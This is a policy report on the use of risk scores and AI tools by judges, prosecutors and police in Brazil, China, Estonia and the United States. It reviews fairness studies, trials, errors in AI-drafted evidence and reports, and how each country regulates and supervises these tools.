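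The best test of a risk score's fairness depends on what the score leads to. If a high score puts someone in jail, a false positive means an innocent person loses weeks of freedom and perhaps a job, and the difference between false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.17 is a serious injustice. That difference hardly matters if a high score only leads to an extra text message, and equal reliability then seems the better test. In New Jersey, a score of 6 on either scale leads to a recommendation against release for anyone whose charge allows detention, so the false positive rate deserves the most attention there.

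The base rate is also open to dispute, because researchers usually measure new arrests, not new crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. The tool will then look equally reliable for both groups while overstating the danger in one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that missed hearings are a sounder measure because they depend less on where police patrol. This favours scoring missed hearings separately, as the PSA does, although a missed hearing may reflect poverty as much as evasion.

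A review of 11 studies of bail tools found that the tools usually predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. These studies mostly used Northpointe's definition of fairness, so they cannot settle ProPublica's complaint. The dispute made Brazil's judicial council wary, and Brazil now bans court software that predicts reoffending.

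### Do judges do better than the score?

A fair assessment compares risk scores with real judges, who also make mistakes. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and compared it with the judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people who faced a serious charge as dangerous.

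In the researchers' simulation, using the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are upper limits for a purpose-built model that no judge was using, and they don't apply to the PSA or COMPAS.

Such comparisons lack some data because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges released showed what might have happened to those whom the strict judges jailed.

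*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes how Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used random assignment to study judges in an American city, with data from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, along with details that the algorithm did not use, such as the current charges and the defendant's mental health. They jailed 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have jailed.

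A judge may override a recommendation simply because they accept more risk than its designers did. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had chosen the 70. On average, the judges' own choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, or 24 more cases for every 1,000 people released.

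About 90% of the 62 judges in the study did worse than the algorithm. The judges who did better said they considered things the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others put more weight on demographic facts, including race, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. These comparisons are tentative because the better group contained only about six judges.

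The weaker judges were also less likely to release defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not fall.

In this study, "better" means fewer missed hearings and arrests for a given number of releases. A judge who jails a man accused of beating his wife may be trying to prevent one grave crime, which would count the same as any other new arrest. Some overrides that look like mistakes may reflect this priority. But that would hardly explain why an unrelated case should affect a judge's decision.

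In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at how often judges accept a recommendation to release. Fifteen percent of judges accepted it less than 40% of the time, and 22% accepted it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight to the defendant's record and the grade of the charge. A judge's age, former occupation and district helped predict their behaviour, but half of the variation between judges remained unexplained.

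Judges who usually followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, but reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants. These rates cover everyone assigned to a judge, whether released or not. Equal rates among released defendants alone would have meant about three times as many new offences. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often. RAND concludes that judges who seldom followed it could release more people without harming public safety.

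These results come from comparing judges who chose how far to follow the tool. Judges who trust the score may also differ in other ways, such as ordering better support for the people they release. Telling sceptical judges to follow the recommendations might therefore achieve less than the comparison suggests.

### A randomised trial

The best way to test whether a score changes anything is to randomly choose the cases in which judges see it. The first field trial to do this used the PSA in 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. But they released people who later offended, and were too strict with people who did not, at rates that were not significantly different from those in cases without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held for men and women and across racial groups.

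Judges would often have made the same decision without the score, so a 70% agreement rate does not show how much it influences them. The score may matter mainly in close cases. In one Dane County hearing, described in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence wanted a signature bond, which costs nothing unless the defendant breaks its terms. The court official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

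The trial rules out a dramatic effect and leaves room for a small one. The main outcomes occurred in nearly 30% of cases. With about 945 cases in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 945) ≈ 0.041,

or four percentage points either way. Even if every judge had followed an algorithm as good as the one in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's city, the gain of 2.4 points could have disappeared in the noise.

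An analysis of the same trial also compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The recommendations did worse because they called for cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, because the two studies involved different tools, places and measures. A court cannot assume that its judges or its risk score will perform like those elsewhere.

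Earlier studies suggest larger effects but are less reliable. A review of 22 observational studies found that after courts introduced risk tools, the odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. In a court that had jailed 40% of defendants, a 37% fall in the odds would reduce that share to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often introduce risk scores together with other reforms, such as court date reminders or less cash bail, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of those reforms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the overall effects on bail and sentencing decisions to be modest at most.

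### Automation bias and selective override

Chinese prosecutors found it very hard to depart from a suggested sentence once it was on the screen. American judges seem to find it easier, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the research that these judges rely too much on risk scores. In laboratory experiments, one group of participants changed its predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence weakened over the years, whereas growing automation bias would have strengthened it.

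The difference may arise partly because a Jiangsu judge whose sentence triggers an alert has to explain the sentence to court leaders, while American court systems generally cannot require judges to follow a bail recommendation.

Judges can introduce their own bias when they reject the score, however, and in Virginia this made outcomes less equal. Judges there were more lenient than the tool recommended towards defendants of certain ages, marital statuses or employment circumstances, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied.

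Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges who handled bail hearings there, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one court. Most of the judges used risk scores selectively, citing a score when it supported a decision they needed to defend and setting it aside when it did not.

One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted using a low score to justify a release that the victim opposed. In a case involving a tenth of a gram of crack, Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old with a long record because the score reflected old offences. Esthappan later watched Garcia interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The client was accused of carrying a gun with an extended magazine, and Garcia ordered detention.

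Garcia may have been right both times. The score could not account for the weapon, and New Jersey's framework adds special rules for guns for the same reason. But Esthappan worries that judges decide charge by charge when to rely on the statistics, which brings back the personal moral judgments the tools were supposed to reduce.

Political pressure also pushes judges toward detention. If a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, the story may be on the news, and in two of the four courts the judges had to win re-election. Nobody reports on the defendant who sat in jail and would have come back to court. A judge who follows a low score can put some of the blame for a bad release on the score, but ordering detention despite a low score carries no political risk.

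Interviews reveal how judges explain their behavior but not how often they behave that way. The four courts also used different tools, so a judge's distrust may have been a reasonable response to a poor tool. Still, the pattern would help explain why a score can have little effect on average but a large effect in particular cases.

Automation bias may persist in the most hurried hearings without showing up in averages across all hearings. Judge Brown told Esthappan about checking the reasons behind a high score to decide whether to agree with it. But Brown also said the scores are most useful on days without time to prepare, when a judge opens the file, goes to the number and skips the rest.

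## AI in the prosecutor's office

Judges set bail and sentences only in the cases that prosecutors decide to bring. Prosecutors choose whether to charge a suspect, with which offence and, in many countries, what sentence to request. Someone charged with robbery instead of theft faces a longer possible sentence before a judge has read the case, and may plead guilty to theft to avoid that risk. Judges normally give public reasons for their rulings, but prosecutors usually keep their reasons for dropping or reducing a charge in their own files.

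Shan (2026) reported in the prosecutors' newspaper that China's procuratorates (prosecutors' offices) received cases against 1.75 million people for possible prosecution in 2025. They charged 1.404 million, according to Ying Yong's report to the national legislature in March 2026. Because some cases carry over between years, the two totals don't cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that about one suspect in five never reached a court.

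Outsiders can learn little about these choices from the totals. Prosecutions fell by 13.9% in 2025, while the number of people referred for prosecution fell by 19.3%, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026). The share of referrals that led to charges therefore rose from about 75% to about 80%, perhaps because police referred fewer weak cases or because prosecutors became more willing to charge.

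Software mistakes at this stage can easily go unnoticed. If a summary leaves out an alibi witness, a prosecutor may bring a charge they would not have brought after reading the full file. The prosecutor may also drop a case because the summary left out an incriminating message, and the victim will not find out why.

### Reading the file and finding contradictions

In April 2025 the procuratorates of Anhui, a province in eastern China, launched an AI assistant for criminal cases across the province. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists ten functions for it, including reviewing the file, filling in the case record, checking whether the police followed procedure, pointing out inconsistencies, suggesting articles of law and drafting documents. According to official reports, prosecutors have used it in thousands of cases and now review files much faster.

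To find inconsistencies, a program can turn each statement into a list of facts and compare the lists. If a witness says the suspect left a bar at 9:00, the suspect says 9:30, and a payment record shows 9:10, the program can quickly flag the conflict, which a prosecutor might miss in a long case file. It cannot easily judge whether the conflict matters. Honest witnesses often disagree about times, and statements that match word for word may be more suspicious because someone may have copied them or coached the witnesses.

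Chinese police now use large language models such as DeepSeek to look for gaps in evidence before they send a file to prosecutors, and the Oxford institute reports that prosecutors return fewer files as a result. This is useful if the police fill a gap by finding a missing witness. But if they take a new statement that fits the others better, the prosecutor's own software will find nothing wrong, and the defence may never know that the original statement differed unless that statement stays in the file.

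In Brazil, a similar tool called Jarvis transcribes hearings and gives prosecutors structured summaries of the testimony so they can compare different versions of events. Prosecutors in the state of Rio Grande do Sul use a generative AI system, built with the company Xertica.ai, that transcribes videos, labels the speakers, writes summaries and looks for contradictions. It also analyses "sentiment and bias", which is a doubtful guide to whether a witness is telling the truth, because a frightened witness can sound like a lying one.

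The Oxford institute reports that the Rio Grande do Sul system processed more than 23,400 videos between November 2024 and May 2025 and saved over 11,500 hours of work, or about 29 minutes per video. The reported time saving is "up to 90%". If 90% were typical, a video that once took 33 minutes to analyse would now take a little over three, which is enough time to read a summary but not to check it against the recording. The average saving may well be lower, which would leave more time for checking, but the more time a tool like this saves, the less of the original evidence the prosecutor can watch.

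### Drafting the charge

The prosecutors' office of Brazil's Federal District developed LuminarIA for simple cases. It checks whether a case meets the legal requirements and suggests what to do next. In São Paulo, a feature called Smart Tags identifies the stage a case has reached, such as the calculation of a penalty, and suggests which type of petition to file. Prosecutors in four of the state's offices have used Smart Tags in more than 3,000 cases since April 2023. A wrong suggestion from Smart Tags does little harm, because a prosecutor who opens the file will usually see that the petition doesn't fit.

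The prosecutors' office of Paraíba, a state in northeastern Brazil, introduced apoIA.MP in October 2025. The tool is separate from APOIA, the courts' drafting assistant. It reads the material in the prosecutor's case management system and proposes next steps and text, including text for indictments, which the prosecutor can edit.

An indictment gives one side's account, so a program that writes one well will arrange the facts to fit the offence. It may give little attention to facts that point the other way unless its developers instruct it to. A prosecutor drafting from scratch has to check whether each element of the crime has evidence behind it. A fluent draft makes it easier to assume that someone has already checked. A better design might produce both a draft charge and the best case for dropping it, and let the prosecutor choose.

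American prosecutors have had trouble with invented citations. In 2025 Jesse Wilson, the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor in his office had used AI to prepare a filing with an inaccurate citation. The office withdrew the filing. Defence lawyers said they had found similar errors in other filings, including one in the case of Kyle Kjoller, whom prosecutors wanted to keep in jail before trial. Wilson's office attributed those mistakes to human error.

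People outside the office can't easily tell whether AI caused a wrong citation, because a lawyer working too fast can make the same mistake. The cause hardly matters to the defendant. At a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes, a public defender has no time to look up every precedent in the prosecution's brief, and the client may spend weeks in jail before somebody does.

### Proposing a sentence in China

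Prosecutors in China and elsewhere also recommend sentences to the court. In China these recommendations carry unusual weight because of the leniency procedure for suspects who admit guilt and accept punishment, added to the criminal procedure law in 2018. The prosecutor explains the charge, hears the suspect and the defence, and proposes a lower sentence than the suspect could otherwise expect. The suspect then signs a statement in the presence of a lawyer, who may be a duty lawyer with little time to study the file.

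The court must check that the suspect signed voluntarily and that the facts support the charge. Under the law, the court should then generally adopt the prosecutor's charge and proposed sentence. Exceptions include cases where the conduct is not a crime, the defendant pleaded against their will or denies the facts, or the court finds a different offence. If the judge thinks the proposed sentence is clearly inappropriate, the prosecutor may revise it. If the prosecutor refuses or the revised sentence is still inappropriate, the judge sets the sentence.

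The procuratorate reports that prosecutors used this procedure in more than 85% of cases in 2021, and that courts adopted more than 97% of the proposed sentences. Wu and Lin found much lower acceptance rates in Shanghai, about three in four at best. The two counts may cover different years or define acceptance differently. The procedure suits the ordinary work of Chinese prosecutors, since 85.2% of the people whose cases they concluded in 2025 were accused of minor offences, according to Shan.

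Chinese prosecutors can use Xiao Baogong, a commercial system that suggests a penalty based on the details of a case and past judgments in similar ones. They may ignore the suggestion, and judges can consult the system too. It is named after Bao Zheng, a Song dynasty official remembered in Chinese stories as an incorruptible judge. The Oxford institute separately lists "Little Judge Bao", which a district procuratorate in Guangdong province has used since 2022 and which draws on legal interpretations as well as precedents. The two are probably the same product, since "Little Judge Bao" is a translation of "Xiao Baogong".

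The leniency procedure turns this suggestion into something close to a decision. Suppose that prosecutors kept the software's number in 80% of cases (an invented figure, as nobody has published the real one) and that courts adopted 97% of proposals. The software's number would then become the sentence in

0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 78% of cases.

A defendant can serve longer than the judge thinks right even if no one is careless. The prosecutor may think the proposed sentence is reasonable, the suspect may want to go home sooner, and the judge must by law accept a proposal unless something is clearly wrong with it. If the judge would have chosen ten months and the proposal is twelve, the difference is probably too small to count as clearly inappropriate, so the defendant serves the extra two months.

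The suspect also has to decide whether to sign before any court has reviewed the proposed sentence. An experienced defence lawyer could say whether twelve months is high for this kind of theft, but a suspect who has met a duty lawyer only briefly has little to compare it with and may not know that a program produced the figure.

Past judgments also become a weaker source of training data as the procedure spreads. Developers train sentencing software on judgments because these record what judges thought a crime deserved. But if courts adopt nearly all proposals, most of the recent judgments record what prosecutors proposed, and some of those proposals came from software. A program trained on them will partly learn from the output of earlier programs. Its predictions could then increasingly match the judgments, but this would not show that the sentences are right. Developers could reduce this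 problem by giving more weight to contested cases, in which a judge set the sentence after hearing both sides, but these are rarer and usually more serious.

An accurate suggestion could still help suspects if the defence also sees it, because it could stop a prosecutor from threatening an exaggerated sentence to get a signature.

### Searching other data for new cases

Chinese procuratorates prosecute crimes, supervise the police, courts and prisons, and bring public-interest lawsuits, for example over pollution. Prosecutors have built what they call big-data supervision models to find cases that nobody has reported to them.

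A model of this kind can be a simple rule. Suppose prosecutors want to find people who still hold a driving licence after being convicted of drunk driving. They match the list of convictions against the licence register, and every name on both lists is a lead. Someone then has to check each lead, because the licence office may have been slow to update its records or two people may share a name.

Chinese prosecutors had developed more than 6,000 models by November 2024, according to official figures in *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, published by the state broadcaster CGTN. The models reportedly produced more than 600,000 leads and 140,000 formal cases, and led to the recovery of over 10 billion yuan. That is an average of about 100 leads and 23 cases per model and 71,000 yuan per case, although a few very large cases may account for much of the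 money.

About 23% of the leads became cases. The other 77% may include false matches, breaches too small to pursue and leads that prosecutors had not yet examined, so 77% is not an error rate. Still, the models drew official attention to hundreds of thousands of matters that had led to no formal case by that date. How much this matters depends on how prosecutors checked them, because questioning an employer about a worker might cause harm, while looking up a register does not.

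The number of models is also a poor measure of success. Only about 580 of the 6,000 had reached the national platform, where other offices could copy them. A procuratorate that wants to show progress can easily add another model, much as Brazilian courts built one summariser after another.

From December 2022 to June 2023, nine Chinese procuratorates, including Beijing's, tried a system that read criminal judgments and identified possible grounds for challenging them. A judge may therefore get a sentence-deviation warning from the court's own system, and a prosecutor's program may then check the judgment for faults. If both programs learn from similar past cases, both could flag an unusual but justified sentence, and the second alert would wrongly look like independent confirmation.

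### When software writes the evidence

Some of the software that most affects prosecutors is used by the police. In the United States, a growing number of police departments use generative AI to write reports. The best-known product is Draft One, which the body camera manufacturer Axon introduced in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects the text and signs it.

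Prosecutors often decide on a charge with little more than the police report, and in most cases the officer never has to defend it in court because the defendant pleads guilty. Officers traditionally write the report from what they saw and remembered, but an AI draft made from recorded audio cannot include a gesture or a smell unless someone mentioned it aloud. Officers who read the draft before giving their own account may also come to remember the event as the draft describes it.

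In September 2024 the prosecutor's office of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It gave the example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Officers certify their reports under penalty of perjury, so an overlooked error can damage the officer's credibility in later cases as well.

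When police in Heber City, Utah, tested such software in late 2025, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The King County error is more worrying because it was plausible, whereas any reader would catch this one.

The time saving is uncertain too. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with the AI tool did not finish their reports any faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but much of an officer's time goes into checking and adding facts, and better AI writing does not remove that work.

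Two states have made rules for police reports written with generative AI. A 2025 Utah law requires a notice on these reports, and the author must certify that they have checked the text. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. This rule is more useful to a defendant because Axon had designed Draft One not to store the original draft, so a lawyer who found a false sentence could not tell whether the program or the officer had written it.

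In April 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice considered a case in which São Paulo prosecutors had charged a man with racial insult for allegedly calling someone a "monkey" at a football stadium, where a cameraman had recorded the scene. According to Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina's *Informativo da jurisprudência dos Tribunais Superiores* (2026), a digest of rulings, official forensic experts examined the audio and did not confirm speech features compatible with the word. The police then had an investigator run the video through the AI tools Gemini and Perplexity. The resulting "technical report" concluded that the man had said the word, and the prosecutors relied on it in the indictment.

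According to a December 2025 decision of the Superior Court of Justice, the defence objected that the report had no official expert behind it, no chain of custody and no guarantee that its result could be reproduced. A São Paulo court had let the prosecution go ahead. On 7 April 2026 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice ruled unanimously that the report could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings because it lacked even minimal reliability.

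The panel rejected some of the defence's arguments. It found nothing unlawful in making the report, and no break in the chain of custody, since nobody disputed that the police had preserved the video properly. Earlier Brazilian rulings had focused on custody. *AI-generated evidence* (Villa Nova de Oliveira and de Figueiredo Ramos, 2026) describes a 2024 decision on WhatsApp screenshots in which the same court required complete documentation of how investigators had obtained the data. The April ruling adds that the analysis of a recording can be unreliable even when the recording is genuine.

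Part of the panel's reasoning is weak. It held that these tools cannot do phonetic analysis because they process text, not sound waves, but some Gemini models accept audio directly, as a future prosecutor could point out. The panel's other reasons are stronger. The experts had explained their method step by step, while the AI report only answered a request to transcribe the audio "faithfully" and in full. Under Brazilian law, a judge may reject an official expert's conclusion only on sound technical or scientific grounds, and a chatbot's answer does not provide them.

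The panel also saw confirmation bias in how the police, prosecutors and lower courts had preferred the AI's answer to the experts'. Even a decent tool would mislead if people kept asking until they got the answer they expected. If each of two programs had a 20% chance of wrongly detecting the word, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Without the report, the prosecution has any witnesses who heard the word and an official analysis that did not find it.

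Brazil's prosecutors remain keen on AI, and in September 2025 they joined their BRICS counterparts in a declaration promoting its use. Estonia's prosecutors have done much less. The Oxford institute lists only trials of "virtual autopsies", in which CT and MRI scans help establish the cause of death without opening the body, and these need not involve AI. They cost less and are easier on families but can miss finer details, so Estonia uses them only when such details are not critical to the investigation. The São Paulo police, by contrast, used a tool of unknown accuracy on the one word that the whole accusation depended on.

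## Who supervises the software and the judges who use it

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice rejected the police's chatbot report only after prosecutors had used it to charge a man. Supervisors can catch such problems earlier if they decide which tools officials may use, test those tools and deal with people who misuse them. The four countries give these jobs to different people.

| | Who approves a court's tool | Who audits it | What follows a breach |
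|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The court that builds or buys it, which must register it nationally | The court; a national committee can order an audit | A deadline for correction; discipline only under general rules for judges |
| China | Courts, under guidance from the Supreme People's Court | Courts, through their own reviews | No specific penalty; discipline under the Judges Law |
| Estonia | So far mainly the justice ministry | From December 2027 the developer, under a national authority | From December 2027, orders and possibly fines |
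| United States | A state, a county or a single judge | The vendor, or local agencies where state law requires it | A withdrawn ruling, an appeal or a misconduct complaint |

In every row, whoever wants a tool also does much of the checking. A lot therefore depends on whether anyone else can overrule them.

### Brazil's risk classes

Brazil has the most detailed rules. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) covers courts throughout the country and sorts their AI tools into three classes. The Supreme Federal Court ranks above the council, so the council probably has no authority over the court's VICTOR software.

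| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software whose output the user cannot change; predictions of crime or reoffending in a judge's reasoning; ranking people by behaviour or social status to assess their claims or testimony; biometric emotion recognition | Courts must shut the tool down and record why |
| High risk | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as crimes; concluding how the law applies to a particular case; profiling behaviour | Registration before development starts, an impact assessment, regular audits |
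| Low risk | Transcription; anonymisation; summaries; grouping cases; drafts that a judge finishes | Registration before use, periodic review |

Brazilian courts register their tools on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for storing, testing and auditing AI models. Each court chooses the risk class of its own tools and has a reason to prefer the low one, because it requires no impact assessment. A national committee can move a tool to another class, on its own initiative or on request.

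A drafting tool can fall into either class, depending on how a judge uses it. Software that writes text for a judge is low risk if the judge supervises it and finishes the document according to the judge's own instructions, but software that reaches a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts is high risk. A judge who decides to dismiss a claim and then asks a program to write up the reasons is therefore using it for a low-risk purpose. If the judge first asks the program who should win, the use is high risk, even if the resulting judgment is identical.

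The impact assessment of a high-risk tool continues for as long as the court uses it. The court should involve lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders whenever possible, and must publish the findings on Sinapses. Auditors do not need unrestricted access to the source code, which is sensible because a court that rents a commercial language model cannot obtain its inner workings. An auditor can still test the model on a few hundred decided cases and count its mistakes.

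Only judges and officials from the courts, the CNJ and the judicial training schools have a vote on the national committee. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and representatives of civil society may speak but not vote, so a public defender who thinks a tool treats poor defendants unfairly has to persuade the judiciary's own members. The bar and the defenders can read audit reports, and the bar can ask the committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights.

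Judges and staff may also use commercial chatbots, and may pay for their own subscription if their court offers no suitable system. They may not use these chatbots for high-risk purposes, or enter confidential material unless they have anonymised or otherwise protected it. Judges must periodically report these subscriptions to the local inspectorate.

An inspectorate that relies on judges' reports will miss anything the judges don't know about, such as the clerk's secret use of ChatGPT in 2024. Practitioners told the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice that compliance with the resolution is still hard to monitor.

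The resolution itself contains no penalties, and it describes the committee's monitoring as "without a disciplinary nature". If the committee finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correction and may inform the authority responsible for discipline. Courts must report incidents that harm their systems, data security or services within 72 hours of identifying them.

Judges who ignore Resolution 615/2025 could still face punishment under the general rules on their conduct. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, argues that CNJ resolutions bind judges, who can face disciplinary proceedings for disobeying them. Ramos cites the February 2025 decision to censure a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks during a jury trial. The CNJ treated the judge's failure to follow its protocol on gender as a breach of duty, although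 the penalty is on hold because the judge has retired on health grounds. It will usually be much harder to prove that a judge signed a draft without checking it than to prove that a judge allowed remarks the whole courtroom could hear.

Courts had until about March 2026 to make their existing tools comply with the rules, but by November 2025 the CNJ had evaluated hardly any of them.

### Why Brazil bans predictions of reoffending

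In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a COMPAS score calculated by a secret method, but set conditions, including that the score must not determine the sentence. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the case influenced the first AI resolution of Brazil's CNJ, in 2020, which discouraged predictive models in criminal matters with a few narrow exceptions. No Brazilian court was using AI in criminal cases at the time, so the CNJ could act before judges had got used to a score or any company had a contract to defend.

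The 2025 resolution turned this discouragement into a ban. Courts may not develop or use software that predicts crimes or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour for use in the reasoning of a judicial decision.

The resolution leaves gaps. A tool like the PSA's failure-to-appear scale might count as high-risk profiling and remain lawful, because it predicts missed hearings rather than crimes. The resolution defines AI as a "machine-based system", which may not cover a score that a clerk adds up on paper. The CNJ also has no authority over the police, who can use predictions before a case reaches a court.

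Brazil's ban on risk scores still lets judges predict for themselves whether a defendant would offend again. They often consider this when deciding whether to detain someone before trial, and nobody routinely checks how often they are right. The American evidence on whether a score would do better is mixed. The ban protects defendants from a secret formula and its unequal error rates, but it could also keep out a good tool. Risk scores have had modest effects at most on American decisions, so Brazil has probably not lost much so far.

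The European Union's AI Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Authorities may use other tools that assess the risk of offending, but those classed as high-risk must meet strict conditions. A score based on earlier convictions could therefore be lawful in Estonia but unlawful in a Brazilian judgment.

### Supervision from above in China

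China's Supreme People's Court set out its main guidance on judges' software in its 2022 Opinions, summarised by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Under the Opinions, AI may only assist judges, however far the technology advances, and users may decline to use a judicial AI service. Courts should carry out ethical, compliance and security reviews, with the help of bodies such as an ethics council, and the "relevant authoritative entities" must be able to examine the software's logic.

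These entities are official bodies. Brazil's bar association can read audit reports on court software, but the institute's account of the Opinions mentions no similar right for Chinese lawyers.

The Opinions are a legally unenforceable policy guideline, and they set no penalty for a court that installs an untested tool. Judges who misuse AI could face discipline under the Judges Law. Each court has a committee that assesses its own judges, while provincial and national committees decide whether a judge deliberately broke the law or caused a wrong judgment through gross negligence. These procedures focus on the judge who signed the judgment, so they are poorly suited to dealing with officials who chose a faulty program.

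The top court also encourages the use of AI to supervise judges, including to warn of rulings that deviate from the usual standard, check for irregularities and prevent corruption. The Jiangsu alerts are therefore an example of national policy. Training in AI tools, however, varies by region and is generally optional, so some judges may have to justify a ruling that differs from a prediction without having learned how the software produces it.

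Other countries also accept software that spots unusual rulings. Brazil's National Council of Justice classes it as low-risk, provided that it does not replace human evaluation and is used only for the court's internal work and to keep case law consistent. The EU's AI Act keeps some tools that detect deviations from earlier decisions out of its high-risk class. This exemption does not cover tools that profile individuals, which includes evaluating their job performance.

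The effect of an alert depends mainly on who receives it and what they can do with it. If only the judge sees it, it works like a colleague's remark that most courts impose lighter sentences for this offence, but if a court president sees it, it can affect the judge's career. Brazil's rules require software to leave users free to reject its output, but do not clearly stop a court president from reading the alerts.

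### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2019, France banned profiling named judges and court clerks, which made much of this kind of analysis a crime. The ban applies to everyone and carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

The French Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling judges, accepting parliament's concern that profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing a court for its likely result. Parliament was thinking mainly of outsiders, such as companies that sell predictions to law firms, whereas in China judges' own superiors compare them.

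The French ban makes it harder for the public to find out whether sentences depend on the judge, because a researcher who compares named judges risks prosecution. Studies of Beijing judgments and American bail hearings have measured such differences between judges. In China, judges' superiors can see patterns that the public mostly cannot, while American researchers and companies compare judges openly. A narrower law could protect judges by keeping these comparisons out of their appraisals and still let researchers use data without judges' names.

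### Estonia's wait for the AI Act

According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Estonia has no binding rules of its own on AI in the courts, which makes the EU's AI Act more important there. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. AI used for purely administrative support that does not affect the outcome of individual cases is not classed as high-risk.

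Krat's anonymisation and Salme's transcripts probably count as administrative support. The AI assistant in the digital case file is harder to classify. It translates and summarises documents and analyses the file's contents, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026). Translation looks administrative, but an analysis of the file could shape how a judge understands the facts.

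The rule-based software that issues payment orders has the most direct legal effect of any Estonian court program, but it probably does not count as AI under the Act.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk tools must manage risks, use good data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The court must choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum time for oversight. Estonia has no mandatory AI training for judges.

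The bans on the most dangerous uses have applied since 2 February 2025, but these high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as justice, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). By December 2027, the Estonian case-file assistant will have been in use for about two years.

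Even then, the first check will usually be internal, because the AI Act lets developers of most judicial tools assess their own compliance. If the justice ministry builds a tool, it will be assessing its own work. A national authority will supervise developers and courts, but it may not interfere with judges' decisions in individual cases.

Until then, it is hard to know how much judges use unapproved AI. The Oxford institute found no reported case of an Estonian judge informally drafting a judgment with AI. But this is weak evidence that judges don't use the free tools, because Viljar Peep, who managed the ministry's judicial reform, told the institute in July 2025 that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals use them.

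Estonia's 2026 reform of court administration affects who will choose the courts' software. Under the old model, the ministry ran the lower courts together with a council that gave approvals and advice. The chief justice set up a working group in October 2023 to move these powers to the judiciary. Leichter-Tammisto, a legal adviser to the chief justice, says the first bill stalled in parliament in 2025 after University of Tartu lawyers warned that it might be unconstitutional. The government dropped a plan to merge all courts of the same level and introduced a new bill in March 2026, which parliament passed in June.

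The council that existed before the reform also wanted the judiciary to control the court information system and receive money to develop it. Whoever runs that system can decide which AI tools appear in a judge's case file and which records of their use the courts keep. According to the Riigikogu's summary, the new law makes a new court administration service responsible for daily support. The summary does not mention the information system, so the ministry may keep more influence over AI than the reform suggests.

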